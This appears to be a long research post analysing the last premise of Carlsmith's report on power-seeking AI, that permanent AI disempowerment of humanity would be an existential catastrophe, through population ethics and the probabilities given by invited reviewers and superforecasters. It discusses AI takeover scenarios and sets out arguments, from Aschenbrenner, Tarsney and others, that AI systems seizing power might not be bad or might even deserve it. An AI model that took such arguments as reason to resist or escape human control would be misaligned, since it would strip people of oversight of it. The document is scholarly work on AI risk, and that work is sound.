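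Thorstad's use of Frick is accurate but incomplete. Frick rejects the argument from extra happy lives and replaces it with another argument for survival. He thinks humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and that the appropriate response is to sustain humanity into the future. Similarly, people who value an endangered species usually want it to survive, not to contain as many animals as possible. A reader who accepts Frick's whole argument would therefore regard extinction as a real loss even if the missing lives were not. But Frick declines to say how weighty the reasons for survival are, so his argument can't show by itself that the loss would be drastic.

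### Suffering descendants and better successors

Thorstad's second reason is that our descendants might suffer, for which he cites David Benatar's book *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). Benatar himself makes a much stronger claim, that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it. Coming into existence therefore brings pains whose absence would have been good, and pleasures whose absence would not have been bad. By this reasoning, even a very happy life harms the person who has it, and a world with nobody in it is better than an inhabited one.

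Benatar accepts human extinction if it happens because people stop having children, but he opposes killing people to bring it about. He could therefore condemn AI systems that wiped out humanity and still think the world was better without people.

The obvious objection to Benatar's asymmetry is that it implies a life of eighty happy years and one toothache would have been better never begun. Someone who rejects the asymmetry can still worry that future suffering will outweigh future happiness. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* offers some reassurance, arguing that future agents will probably care about the things people value now, or about things people are neutral towards, and are very unlikely to value exactly what people disvalue. But the same article says that most of the expected harm plausibly comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents.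 An AI takeover is one of the most likely ways to get such a future, so worry about suffering is at least as good a reason to fear a takeover as to accept it. The article also points out that the universe may not stay empty if humanity goes extinct. After a takeover, the machines would remain and might be able to suffer.

The third ground is that posthuman replacements might be wiser and more numerous than people. Thorstad cites an article by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg on spreading between galaxies, and *The case for strong longtermism* by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones, so a future that belonged to such descendants would still have humans in their sense of the word.

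Whether the systems that took over would be wise is a question of prediction, but one can also ask how good the outcome would be if they were. For a total utilitarian, a large enough population of machines could make their world better than a human one. Ten billion people with a well-being of 100 each have a total of 1 trillion units, while ten trillion machines with 0.2 each have 2 trillion. On this view the machines' world is twice as good, although every life in it is barely worth living. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion.

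*Eigenism* (2026) describes such reasoning as a temptation to replace humanity. It warns that utilitarians who think AI systems have moral standing might deliberately release rogue systems to stop humans from locking in their control of the long-term future. It answers that well-being has moral weight only when it is connected to the well-being of others, and that individuals have the most weight when they bring something irreplaceable to a community. On this view, billions of interchangeable machines would add little. A drawback is that a lonely person with no unusual talents would seem to matter less than a popular one. And if AI systems ran everything, humans might be the ones who contribute little that is irreplaceable.

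A reply that assumes less is that humanity could deliberately create wise and numerous successors. Such successors count in favour of a takeover only if people who kept control would not have brought about anything as good.

### When people survive

Thorstad presents all three grounds as reasons to think that "a future without humanity" would not be catastrophic. That phrase suggests extinction, but the disempowerment premise is also true if billions of people live on without power. The table shows how each ground applies to three outcomes for people.

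| Ground for denial | Everyone dies | Comfortable survivors | Miserable survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating happy people adds no value | The deaths count, but the missing generations don't | Missing people don't count, but worse lives do | No help, since creating miserable people is bad |
| Existence brings suffering | Helps if nothing that remains can suffer | Helps only if there is less suffering than there would otherwise have been | Little help |
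| Successors are wiser and more numerous | Helps if true | Helps if true | Helps only if the good in their lives outweighs the misery |

Neutrality about creating happy people weakens the case for calling a takeover an existential catastrophe more when people survive in comfort than when they die. The usual reason for calling comfortable disempowerment an existential catastrophe is that people who keep only the Earth lose almost all the lives they could have created elsewhere. Someone neutral about creating those lives can dismiss that loss, and there are no deaths to count against the takeover. How well the survivors live still matters. Suppose the same number of people live on Earth in either case, with an average well-being of 5 if they govern themselves and 4 if the machines govern them. Frick's comparison of P and Q implies that the second future is worse, but only a fifth of the well-being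 is lost. If the average fell to 1, the loss would be four-fifths, which could again be catastrophic.

A takeover might harm people and also create many contented machines. Broome's main objection to neutrality, as Frick presents it, is that it can cancel out harms, and an example with invented numbers shows how. The first number is the well-being of the people alive now, and the second is that of an equally large group of machines:

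A = (5, Ω)

B = (5, 1)

C = (4, 4)

Outcome A contains only people. B adds machines whose lives are just worth living, so if creating them is neutral, B is not worse than A. C contains the same people and machines as B, but total well-being is higher and shared equally, so C is better than B. So C can't be worse than A. If it were, B would be too, because B is worse than C. Yet everyone who exists in A is worse off in C.

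Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" and treats its greediness as a reason to give up the idea. Frick replies that the most plausible version of neutrality doesn't have to avoid greediness. If a takeover left people worse off but also created many machines with good lives, a reader who agreed with Frick could not conclude from the harm to people alone that it made the world worse. This reader might have no definite loss in well-being to compare with a threshold.

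Frick's reason for sustaining humanity is also harder to apply when people survive. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* that most people, when pressed, don't think humanity is simply all the humans who are alive, but seem to think of it as something like a corporate entity, independent of its members. She notes that Frick leaves open what it means for humanity to survive. If the survival of the species is enough, comfortable people without power would preserve what he values. If humanity includes a history of politics, science and art that people direct for themselves, these people might preserve it only as a zoo preserves a species that is extinct in the wild.

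Humans who survived an AI takeover would go on having children, which Benatar considers a harm to the children, so the takeover would not bring about the empty world he prefers. By his argument, it could still count as an improvement if a human-led civilisation would have filled the galaxy with people, because far fewer people would come into existence after a takeover.

### A disaster that need not be existential

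Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would destroy all the good that future generations might have enjoyed. Someone who gives no special weight to the far future would probably think the opposite, since the first war already causes nearly all the deaths.

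This person could still regard an AI takeover that killed everyone as the worst event in history. If 8 billion people have an average of 40 years left to live, their deaths would take away 320 billion years of life, not counting later generations.

Whether someone who cares only about people now alive would call human extinction an existential catastrophe depends on how they understand the term. If they measure the loss as a share of everything they care about, extinction qualifies because it destroys all of it. But Carlsmith chose the term with people who care about the long-term future in mind, and someone who doesn't share that concern may decide that the term doesn't fit their values. They might then give the final premise a low probability even if they fear disempowerment as much as Carlsmith does.

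They would also distinguish more sharply between kinds of takeover. If AI systems took control but let everyone now alive live long, pleasant lives, this person might consider it a serious injustice but not a disaster. Someone who cares mainly about the far future could think this outcome almost as bad as extinction.

Thorstad points out that longtermists often name AI as the leading source of existential risk this century. If the arguments for that risk are weak, so is part of the case for longtermism, and problems such as poverty and global health may deserve more attention. But a person can reject longtermism and still have a strong reason to prevent a takeover by 2070, since many people alive today expect to be alive then.

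### Doubts about facts and values in one probability

Carlsmith puts 95% on the final premise but doesn't say how much of the remaining 5% is doubt about what AI systems would do and how much is doubt about what would be good. An invented example shows how the two can combine. Suppose a takeover avoids being an existential catastrophe only if two things are true: the AI systems fill the future with contented machines, and the lives of those machines make up for what humanity loses. If a reader gives the first a probability of 20% and the second 25%, and treats them as independent, then

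P(not a catastrophe) = 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%,

and the final premise gets 95%. The 20% is a forecast, and the 25% is a credence in a moral view.

If this reader became certain that the machines would be numerous and contented, their probability for the final premise would fall to 75%. If a philosopher instead convinced them that such lives would make up for the loss, it would fall to 80%, even though they had learned nothing new about AI. Other readers might reach 95% through only one kind of doubt. One might be sure that contented machines would make up for the loss but see only a 5% chance of getting them. Another might be sure of getting them but see only a 5% chance that they would make up for the loss. New research on AI consciousness could greatly change the estimate of the reader who doubts that there will be contented machines, and leave the other's unchanged.

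If there are moral truths, assigning a probability to a moral claim resembles a mathematician's confidence in an unproved conjecture. If there aren't, the probability could express how likely a person thinks they are to hold the view after more reflection. Carlsmith's suggestion that such a credence should concern what he would believe after six months of thought makes sense on either account. Broome's position on extinction shows that moral doubt can be real, since he could know exactly how many people would never live and how happy they would have been, and still not know whether their absence was bad.

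Many moral views can bear on the final premise. Andreas Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* covers negative, total, critical-level and average utilitarianism, among other theories. A reader can assign a credence to each theory, estimate how likely a takeover is to be an existential catastrophe if that theory is true, and average the estimates, weighted by credence. For example, a reader with 80% credence in theories that make the final premise 99% likely and 20% in theories that make it 50% likely would get about 89%.

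That average leaves out how much is at stake on each theory. Two people might both think there is a 5% chance that a takeover would not be an existential catastrophe, but one might think it would then be slightly bad and the other that it would be the best thing that ever happened. To account for this difference, they would need a common scale for comparing the theories, and philosophers have not agreed on one. A total utilitarian counts trillions of possible lives that a follower of Narveson doesn't, and it is unclear how many of those lives should count as much as the death of one existing person.

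## What the invited reviewers said about the final premise

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review a draft of Carlsmith's report. Carlsmith published twelve of the reviews, with some replies, in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, along with a table of each reviewer's probabilities and main objections. Ten of these reviewers gave their names, and the other two are identified only as a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. An economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public in this format.

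The twelve reviewers are not a random sample, so an average of their answers would mean little. Carlsmith said in a comment that Open Philanthropy had approached a few people because it expected them to have well-developed views that were more optimistic or more pessimistic than his. It wanted to see how thoughtful people from other backgrounds would react, and it also sent an open invitation to the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford. It did not make it a priority to find out what machine-learning researchers in particular thought.

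### The questionnaire

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021) contains the whole questionnaire with his answers. The last two of the twenty questions ask for permission to publish. Most parts summarise one stage of the argument, then ask for comments and a rough probability conditional on the earlier premises.

For the final premise, reviewers were asked how likely it is that the disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and "Any comments on this section?" In the parts on incentives, alignment, deployment and correction, they had to say whether Carlsmith's reasoning persuaded them and, if not, why. The part on catastrophe had no such question, so a reviewer could answer it in full with a single number.

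A footnote suggests defining the probabilities by bets. Someone who thinks a claim less than 10% likely would rather bet on a ten-sided die coming up 1 than on the claim being true. This works in principle for the disempowerment premise, but two bettors with different values would not agree on who should settle a bet on the catastrophe premise.

The questionnaire also describes an existential catastrophe a little differently from the report. It refers to the paths along which "earth-originating civilization could develop", whereas the report refers to "human civilization" and includes the word "realistically". A civilisation of machines built on Earth fits the questionnaire's wording more easily than the report's. A reviewer who followed the questionnaire's wording might count a good future for those machines as part of what civilisation could still achieve, and so give the final premise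 a lower probability.

### The twelve sets of answers

The reviewers appear below in order of their credence in the final premise, with Carlsmith's own figures for comparison.

| Reviewer | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall, by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Neel Nanda | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| David Thorstad | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Eli Lifland | 80% | 95% | 30% |
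| *Carlsmith* | *40%* | *95%* | *5%* |
| Ben Levinstein | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Christian Tarsney | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 1 (engineer) | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Anonymous 2 (computer scientist) | far below 1% | far below 0.1%, perhaps misread | below 0.001% |
| Nate Soares | no separate figure | no separate figure | above 77% |
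| David Wallace | 75% | no answer | 2% |

A reviewer's overall figure doesn't always equal the product of their six credences. Kokotajlo's credences multiply to about 44%, but he said his real view was more pessimistic. Garfinkel's multiply to 0.4%, which surprised him because he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent.

### Reviewers who stayed close to 95 percent

Lifland, a forecaster, gives the same probabilities as Carlsmith for the final premise (95%) and for the first, on whether the systems will be feasible (65%). His total is 30%, about six times Carlsmith's, because he gives higher probabilities for the four premises in between: 90% instead of 80% for incentives, 75% instead of 40% for alignment difficulty, 90% instead of 65% for high-impact failures, and 80% instead of 40% for disempowerment. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI in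 any way at about 35% to 40%.

Kokotajlo, Nanda and Thorstad all raised the figure to 98%. Carlsmith's table gives no reason for these changes, and the comments it attributes to the three reviewers are about earlier steps. According to the table, Kokotajlo thought disempowerment was very likely once there had been high-impact failures, Nanda wanted warning shots treated separately, and Thorstad doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent. Levinstein lowered the figure slightly, to 90%. His main points also concern how AI systems might gain power, including the possibility that people would hand it over voluntarily and the advantages humans might have besides intelligence.

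A reviewer who gave a high number without explaining it may have thought about futures run by AI systems and found nearly all of them terrible, taken the premise to be close to true by definition, or seen no reason to depart from Carlsmith's 95%. All the reviewers had the report to read before they answered, and even Aschenbrenner, who disagreed, gave his figure alongside Carlsmith's.

Thorstad gave the final premise 98%, even though his total is by far the lowest that anyone calculated from all six premises. When he reviewed the draft, he thought a permanent loss of human power was almost impossible, but that it would almost certainly be catastrophic if it happened. He defends no objection to the final premise in his later paper, so the paper doesn't show that he had changed his mind about it.

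### Aschenbrenner's 50 percent

Aschenbrenner gave the final premise the lowest probability of anyone whose answer is clear, and explained his reasoning at length. He said he was less steeped in the debate about AI than others. He named correction and catastrophe as his two main disagreements with Carlsmith, and his view of catastrophe depends partly on his view of correction.

He put disempowerment at 20%, half of Carlsmith's figure, because he expects dangerous systems to appear in a world full of other powerful agents. China and Amazon are powerful and, in his view, misaligned to different degrees, but rivals and institutions generally keep such agents in check. People who opposed a rogue system would have specialised AI systems of their own, and could stop chip shipments or bomb its data centres. He also thinks societies are usually too cautious about new technology. For example, the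 United States paused a Covid vaccine over extremely rare side effects, and no country ran human challenge trials in 2020, although getting a vaccine early would have been a huge advantage.

Carlsmith replied that competition among AI systems need not protect people. He imagined several powerful, unconscious systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. They might keep one another in check while humans lost all influence over them. He argued that competition helps only if people can compete too, either with aligned systems as capable as the misaligned ones or with other advantages, such as control of computing power. He considered those other advantages a temporary fix at best if AI capabilities keep growing. He also pointed out that training a system uses more computing power than running it, so a rogue system might be dangerous with a small share of the world's supply.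 On caution, his example of people taking a serious risk was gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous.

Aschenbrenner's first argument about catastrophe concerns conditional probability. If people can usually stop systems with terrible aims, the systems that take over will mostly be ones nobody tried very hard to stop, because their aims were only slightly wrong. He imagines an AI that maximises GDP and understands what GDP is meant to measure, so it doesn't just falsify the statistics. People would end up fairly well off, though the AI might neglect opera. He thinks society already pursues something like this goal, and that an AI might pursue it better, for instance by settling space. He expects the typical takeover to be more like a win for a political party one dislikes than like a Nazi conquest.

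Invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose 20% of misaligned systems have terrible aims and 80% have slightly wrong ones. If people let only 5% of the terrible systems take over but 30% of the others, the share of takeovers by systems with terrible aims is

(0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 4%.

If both kinds take over equally often, the share is 20%. So someone who thinks correction is easy has a reason to expect takeover to be milder as well as less likely.

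Carlsmith thinks that in most worlds where the first five premises hold, people would have wanted to stop the takeover but been unable to. He also disputes the idea that slightly wrong aims would be harmless. He finds it plausible that human values are fragile, meaning that people would be happy with few of the sets of values a very powerful agent might pursue to the limit. GDP and welfare go together today, but he expects that to change if a powerful system maximises GDP. For instance, machines could raise output by producing goods for other machines, without making any person better off. He fears values that have nothing to do with what people care about, rather than the evil values that the Nazi comparison suggests.

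It is also harder to imagine a relaxed public if the fourth premise is true, because misaligned systems have by then done over $1 trillion of damage. Aschenbrenner replies that climate change has shown that people will tolerate harm on that scale. But people who tolerate climate change know that no rival agent is causing it to gain power.

His second argument is that the AI systems might have better values than people. Evolution is crude and was not aimed at morality, yet it produced beings with a sophisticated morality, so he sees no reason why training could not do the same. A more intelligent system might also be more likely to know what is right. He starts from even odds that AI values would be better than human ones, and he halves the probability of disempowerment (a "50% haircut") to get the probability of catastrophe.

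Carlsmith asked whether training a system to maximise clicks would give it anything like human morality and, if not, whether Aschenbrenner was really neutral between the system's values and his own. He suspected that anyone who said they were neutral was sceptical about morality in general. He thought that which values are right for people depends closely on what they happen to care about, and that a misaligned system would probably not care about the same things.

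Treating the two sets of values as equally likely to be better is a weak basis for 50%, because it ignores that these systems have already taken power. Garfinkel offers a better reason for hope in his own *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Much as Davidson later did, he contrasts training with evolution, and he notes that developers could regularly reward a system for giving up power. But he uses this to argue that dangerous systems may be easy to avoid, which would lower the probability of an earlier premise, not the last one.

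Carlsmith accepted part of Aschenbrenner's case. He wrote that someone pessimistic enough about where humanity is heading could reasonably think that a takeover destroys less of value. But he expected to be more optimistic about humanity himself, particularly when the alternative was a system with an arbitrary aim such as maximising clicks.

### Where the two steps overlap

Aschenbrenner's two figures are difficult to multiply. In a note to his 20%, he explains that he mostly counts catastrophic disempowerment and leaves out the subtle kind. He adds that his 50% for the final premise would have been lower if he had included more of the subtle cases.

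If the 20% already excludes every takeover that turns out tolerably, the final premise should be close to 100%, and his total would be about 1%. If the 20% covers every takeover, the final 50% is a separate judgment, and his total is the 0.5% he reports. Since he says "mostly", a figure between the two may express his view best. He could also have reached 0.5% by giving disempowerment 40% and catastrophe 25%, but he would then appear to agree with Carlsmith about how likely people are to lose power and disagree only about what would follow.

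Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, questioned what the premise covers. He found the report much clearer than almost all other writing on the subject, but still could not tell which outcomes count as the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity. Extinction clearly counts, as does imprisonment or severe persecution by a government of machines that takes no human advice. He wasn't sure whether Carlsmith mainly had those outcomes in mind or what else would qualify, which was one reason he found it hard to assign a probability to the report's central claim.

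His test case is the world of Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which software copies of human brains do nearly all the work. He could see arguments both for and against saying that humanity in that world has been permanently disempowered.

Carlsmith answered that Garfinkel's clear cases were close to the ones he considered most likely. He would add worlds where nobody persecutes humans but they lack the resources and opportunities to pursue their aims, especially on a cosmic scale. He tends to regard copied human brains as human in the sense that matters, so their rise would not be a loss of power for humanity. If they weren't human, whether humanity had lost power would depend on how deliberately people had let them take over. He admitted that a series of voluntary trades leading to a result most people would have rejected on reflection was an edge case for his definitions, and could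 matter in practice.

If the copies in *The Age of Em* lead good lives, reviewers who count that world as disempowerment have to give the final premise a lower probability than they would if they excluded it. Garfinkel's 75% might reflect cases like this, but the objections that Carlsmith's table lists for him concern timelines, planning and the ease of making safe systems, and none of them explains the figure. Garfinkel writes in his summary of the argument that accidental disempowerment would almost certainly be an existential catastrophe, but he is restating Carlsmith's conclusion there, not giving his own view.

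According to Garfinkel, Carlsmith's reason for the final premise is that it is hard to imagine accidental disempowerment turning out better than intentional disempowerment. Carlsmith replied that this summary was basically in line with what he meant. But the comparison doesn't establish the premise on its own, because losing power by accident could be worse than giving it up deliberately and still leave most of the future's value intact.

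### Power that humans should have given up

The philosopher Christian Tarsney gives the final premise a probability of 80%. One reason, listed in Carlsmith's table, is that he finds it plausible that in some of the worlds where AI systems disempower people, people should have given the systems power but didn't. No other reviewer gives this reason.

Carlsmith treats unintended loss of power as something to avoid, but Tarsney argues that human intentions can be mistaken. If people refuse power to AI systems that would use it well, and the systems take it anyway, the disempowerment is unintentional and the fifth premise is true. But the future may be about as good as if people had granted the power, so the sixth premise could be false.

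How much this lowers the probability of the final premise depends on why people should have handed over power. If the systems would have governed better, the takeover improves the future, or at least does it little harm. If the systems only had a just claim to some share of power, the takeover might give them what they were owed and still leave the world worse. The table's one-sentence summary fits either reason. Tarsney's argument requires that some of the systems that seize power deserve it. Unlike Aschenbrenner's, it doesn't require takeovers to be mild or people to be indifferent to them.

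The anonymous engineer gives the final premise 70%, lower than Tarsney's figure, and the table contains no explanation for it. The engineer gives disempowerment 90%. The total is about 2% mainly because the engineer gives high-impact failures only a 10% chance, confident that warning shots and feedback would prevent them.

### Answers that do not fit the last premise

Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave no separate figure for the final premise. *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* uses the three-premise version from Carlsmith's appendix, in which the last premise covers both the loss of power and whether that loss would be an existential catastrophe. Soares gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%, which he suspected was too low.

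His answer does put a limit on what he could consistently have said about the final step. Given his first two premises,

P(disempowerment) × P(catastrophe | disempowerment) = 95%.

Neither factor can exceed 100%, so each must be at least 95%. His comments give some indication of why he thought so. He describes an AI that neither loves nor hates humanity, and that might build tiny machines that spread unnoticed into everyone's bloodstream and then kill everyone at once. In that scenario, nobody survives to live comfortably without power. Whether the AI would go on to create something valuable is a separate question, but his figure implies that he thought it unlikely.

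A merged figure can also hide that someone gave the final premise little thought. One commenter on Carlsmith's post, who wasn't an invited reviewer, gave the last three premises a combined 95%, which by the same arithmetic implies at least 95% for the final one. But the commenter admitted to mostly ignoring that premise because it seemed to raise too many problems in ethics, game theory, decision theory and physics.

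Wallace, a philosopher of physics, gave disempowerment 75%, but his entry for the final premise is "N/A". His five other credences multiply to 1.7%, and his stated total is 2%. Any credence above about 88% in the final premise would round to the same total, so he may have considered that premise nearly certain. He may equally have left it out and reported the chance of disempowerment.

The anonymous computer scientist's answer is even harder to use. The table lists a figure far below 0.1% for the final premise, with a note that the reviewer may have misinterpreted the premise. Taken literally, the figure means that if AI systems permanently disempowered humanity, this would almost never be an existential catastrophe. The reviewer may instead have given the probability of the whole chain of events. The reviewer's overall estimate of less than 0.001% is compatible with both readings.

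### How much attention the last step received

Of the table's twelve summaries of objections, only those for Aschenbrenner and Tarsney contain an argument about whether disempowerment would be catastrophic. Six mention timelines, and five mention warning shots. The summaries are brief, so they may omit something a reviewer wrote about the final premise. But Carlsmith had said little about it himself, so reviewers had little to argue with.

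The longer texts show a similar imbalance. Garfinkel found the discussion of instrumental convergence the least convincing part of the report and gave several examples to explain why, including a system that has learned from human feedback to avoid violence and not to use a door marked as a fire exit. In a new building it uses other fire exits, which its designers didn't want, but it still avoids violence. He argues that this system is misaligned but doesn't seek power. Carlsmith found the example useful and agreed that he should say more about such cases. Soares devoted much of his discussion to how an AI might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and whether a capable system has to be a planner. Even Aschenbrenner, who gave the final premise more space than most, wrote considerably more about whether people could stop a takeover.

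### Whether the last step explains the spread in totals

Nine reviewers gave a usable figure for each of the six premises. The table compares the highest and lowest figures for each premise. The last column excludes Thorstad because some of his figures are so low.

| Premise | Lowest and highest | Highest divided by lowest | Same, without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility | 25% to 90% | 3.6 | 3.6 |
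| 2. Incentives | 20% to 90% | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 0.1% to 80% | 800 | 5.3 |
| 4. High-impact failures | 10% to 90% | 9 | 9 |
| 5. Disempowerment | 0.5% to 95% | 190 | 4.8 |
| 6. Catastrophe | 50% to 98% | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The reviewers' probabilities for the final premise have the narrowest range of any premise, or the second narrowest without Thorstad's. Among the other eight reviewers, Kokotajlo has the highest product of premise probabilities and Garfinkel the lowest, and Kokotajlo's is about 108 times Garfinkel's. If both had put the final premise at 95%, Kokotajlo's product would still be about 82 times Garfinkel's. They differ most over alignment difficulty, where Kokotajlo's 75% is five times Garfinkel's 15%.

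A high probability for the final premise also hardly predicts a reviewer's total. The four reviewers who put that premise at 95% or more have totals from 0.00002% to 65%. Using Carlsmith's 95% for the premise would raise the anonymous engineer's total from 2.3% to 3.1% and Tarsney's from 3.5% to 4.2%, both still below Carlsmith's total of 5%.

The final premise matters much more to Aschenbrenner's total, which is about a tenth of Carlsmith's. He accepts Carlsmith's figures for the second, third and fourth premises. His lower figures for the other three, feasibility, disempowerment and catastrophe, divide the total by 2.6, 2 and 1.9 respectively. He said he would be most excited to see further work on deception by AI systems and on sudden jumps in their capabilities. Such work could change his estimate of how likely people are to lose power and of what kind of system would take it, but it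 would not show whether that system's values were better than his own.

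## Why superforecasters gave the final premise 40 percent

Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave the catastrophe premise 40%. That is less than half of Carlsmith's 95%, and lower than the estimate of any invited reviewer who gave a clear answer. The 40% is the median for a group in which many members had at first thought the premise nearly certain and almost as many had thought it unlikely. Some of the low answers may reflect the question's wording more than optimism about how AI systems would use power.

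### How Good Judgment ran the project

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for Good Judgment, a company that supplies forecasts by superforecasters, to review Carlsmith's report and to forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive and how likely it was to ruin humanity's future. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding when FTX collapsed. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), Carlsmith compared the results with his own estimates and published each forecaster's figures.

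In September 2022, Good Judgment collected answers from 21 superforecasters who worked alone. The published data label ten of them AI experts and eleven non-experts. Their survey was very similar to the one the invited reviewers received, plus a question about whether multiplying their six probabilities gave a different result from estimating the overall probability directly. Seventeen of the 21 let Good Judgment publish their reviews.

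Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could work as a team, challenge one another and revise their answers. Other superforecasters added their own forecasts. In May 2023 the company reopened the questions for a last round and took the median of everyone's latest forecast. The 40% therefore comes from a somewhat different group than the original 21.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Median of first answers, September 2022 | Final median, May 2023 |
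|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The forecasters answered the last row separately, so the medians above it need not multiply to the 1%.

The superforecasters' final medians are higher than Carlsmith's figures for the first three premises and much lower for the last three. The largest gap is over disempowerment, the fifth premise, where Carlsmith's figure is eight times theirs. His figure is 2.6 times theirs for high-impact failures, the fourth premise, and 2.4 times theirs for catastrophe, the sixth. One reader commented on Carlsmith's post that the main disagreements seemed to be about the fourth and fifth premises, but by ratio the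 disagreement about the sixth is almost as large as the one about the fourth.

The median estimate for catastrophe also fell by nearly half between September 2022 and May 2023. Either people changed their minds after discussion or the newcomers gave lower answers, and the published figures don't show which.

### Almost nobody in the middle

The first answers to the final premise ranged from 0.1% to 100%, with the middle half between 20% and 98%. Nineteen forecasters gave a single number. AI Expert 10 gave two, for two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged them to 78%. The remaining answer is recorded as "<.5% or 5%", which is low on either figure.

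| First answer to the final premise | AI experts | Non-experts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or less | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 50% to 78% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 95% or more | 2 | 7 | 9 |

In September 2022, nobody gave a figure between 20% and 50%. So none of these people held the view that the later 40% seems to reflect, that a permanent loss of power to AI would be somewhat less likely than not to be an existential catastrophe.

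A median can move a long way when so few answers lie near the middle. The median of all 21 answers is 75% if we count the ambiguous one as low. If three of the nine people who answered 95% or more had switched to 20% or less, the median would have dropped to 20%. So a few people changing their minds, or a few sceptical newcomers, could have caused the fall from 76.5% to 40% without a general change of opinion. The published table gives only the medians for May 2023, so it doesn't show whether the group had moved towards the middle or was still split.

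The AI experts' median answer was 20%, while seven of the eleven non-experts answered 95% or more. This difference is surprising if the premise is mainly about values, since knowing about AI doesn't give anyone special insight into whether a future is good. The two groups may have expected AI systems to do different things with power, or they may have read the question differently. The groups had only ten and eleven people, so chance could also explain much of the difference.

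### What could produce a low answer

A forecaster could have at least four reasons for giving the final premise a low probability. The percentages cannot show which reason a particular forecaster had, but they make some reasons more plausible than others.

The most direct reason would be that a forecaster expected AI systems to rule well, or at least no worse than people. The forecaster who best fits this view is AI Expert 7, who gave disempowerment 33%, not far below Carlsmith's 40%, but catastrophe only 20%. This forecaster also thought that APS systems were likely to be feasible and hard to align, and so evidently took the idea of a takeover seriously. Their total estimate was 0.8%. With Carlsmith's 95% for the last premise, it would have been 3.8%, close to his 5%, so that premise accounts for most of their disagreement.

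A forecaster who instead expects people to regain power has a reason to lower the probability of the fifth premise, which requires the disempowerment to be permanent. Lowering the sixth for the same reason counts it twice. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance that people lose power and a 20% chance that the loss, if it happens, is permanent. The fifth premise then gets 6%. If the forecaster also gives the sixth 20% because people would probably recover, the combined probability falls to 1.2%. It should stay at 6% if the forecaster thinks a permanent loss would certainly be catastrophic.

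Others may have taken "existential" to mean extinction. A world of comfortable people without power would then make the premise false, whatever anyone thought of its value. Superforecasters in another project considered extinction much less likely than mass death. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 1% chance of human extinction. One reason for the gap may be that killing everyone is difficult. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the results, points out that even the worst pandemic might miss remote islands. It adds that participants gave AI the highest risk of extinction, and suggests this may be because an AI could hunt down survivors. Someone with these views who took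 the final premise to be about extinction might well answer 20% or 40%.

Finally, a forecaster might share all of Carlsmith's expectations but value the outcome differently, for instance by caring little about people who would never be born. This is the only one of the four reasons that rests on a moral view alone.

### Low odds of disempowerment and low odds of catastrophe

Forecasters who thought disempowerment unlikely also tended to give the final premise a low probability. The median for the final premise was 95% among the nine forecasters who put disempowerment at 20% or more, and 20% among the seven who put it at 1% or less.

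Someone can doubt that humanity will permanently lose power to AI and still think that such a loss would be catastrophic. Thorstad, for instance, thought it almost impossible but nearly certain to be catastrophic if it happened.

Aschenbrenner had argued that if people can usually stop dangerous systems, the ones that get through will mostly be mild. That argument could reasonably explain the pattern, because superforecasters who were similarly confident in people's ability to correct problems would have reason to lower both figures.

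The other explanation is that some superforecasters did not fully assume the earlier premises were true. When asked how likely a catastrophe would be if AI systems had permanently taken power, they may have given something closer to their overall probability of a catastrophe. This explanation makes several sets of answers easier to understand.

The forecaster listed as AI Expert 9 gave the final premise 10% and the overall risk 15%. If the overall figure means that all six premises are true, these answers contradict each other, because

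P(1 to 6 all true) = P(1 to 5 all true) × P(6 | 1 to 5),

and the first factor can't exceed 100%. The total can therefore never be higher than the probability of the last premise. AI Expert 4's six answers multiply to less than 0.01%, but this person's overall figure was 5%. In both cases the overall figure is the same as the one for disempowerment. They may have treated disempowerment as a forecast of the whole outcome, or their totals may include catastrophes that Carlsmith's premises leave out.

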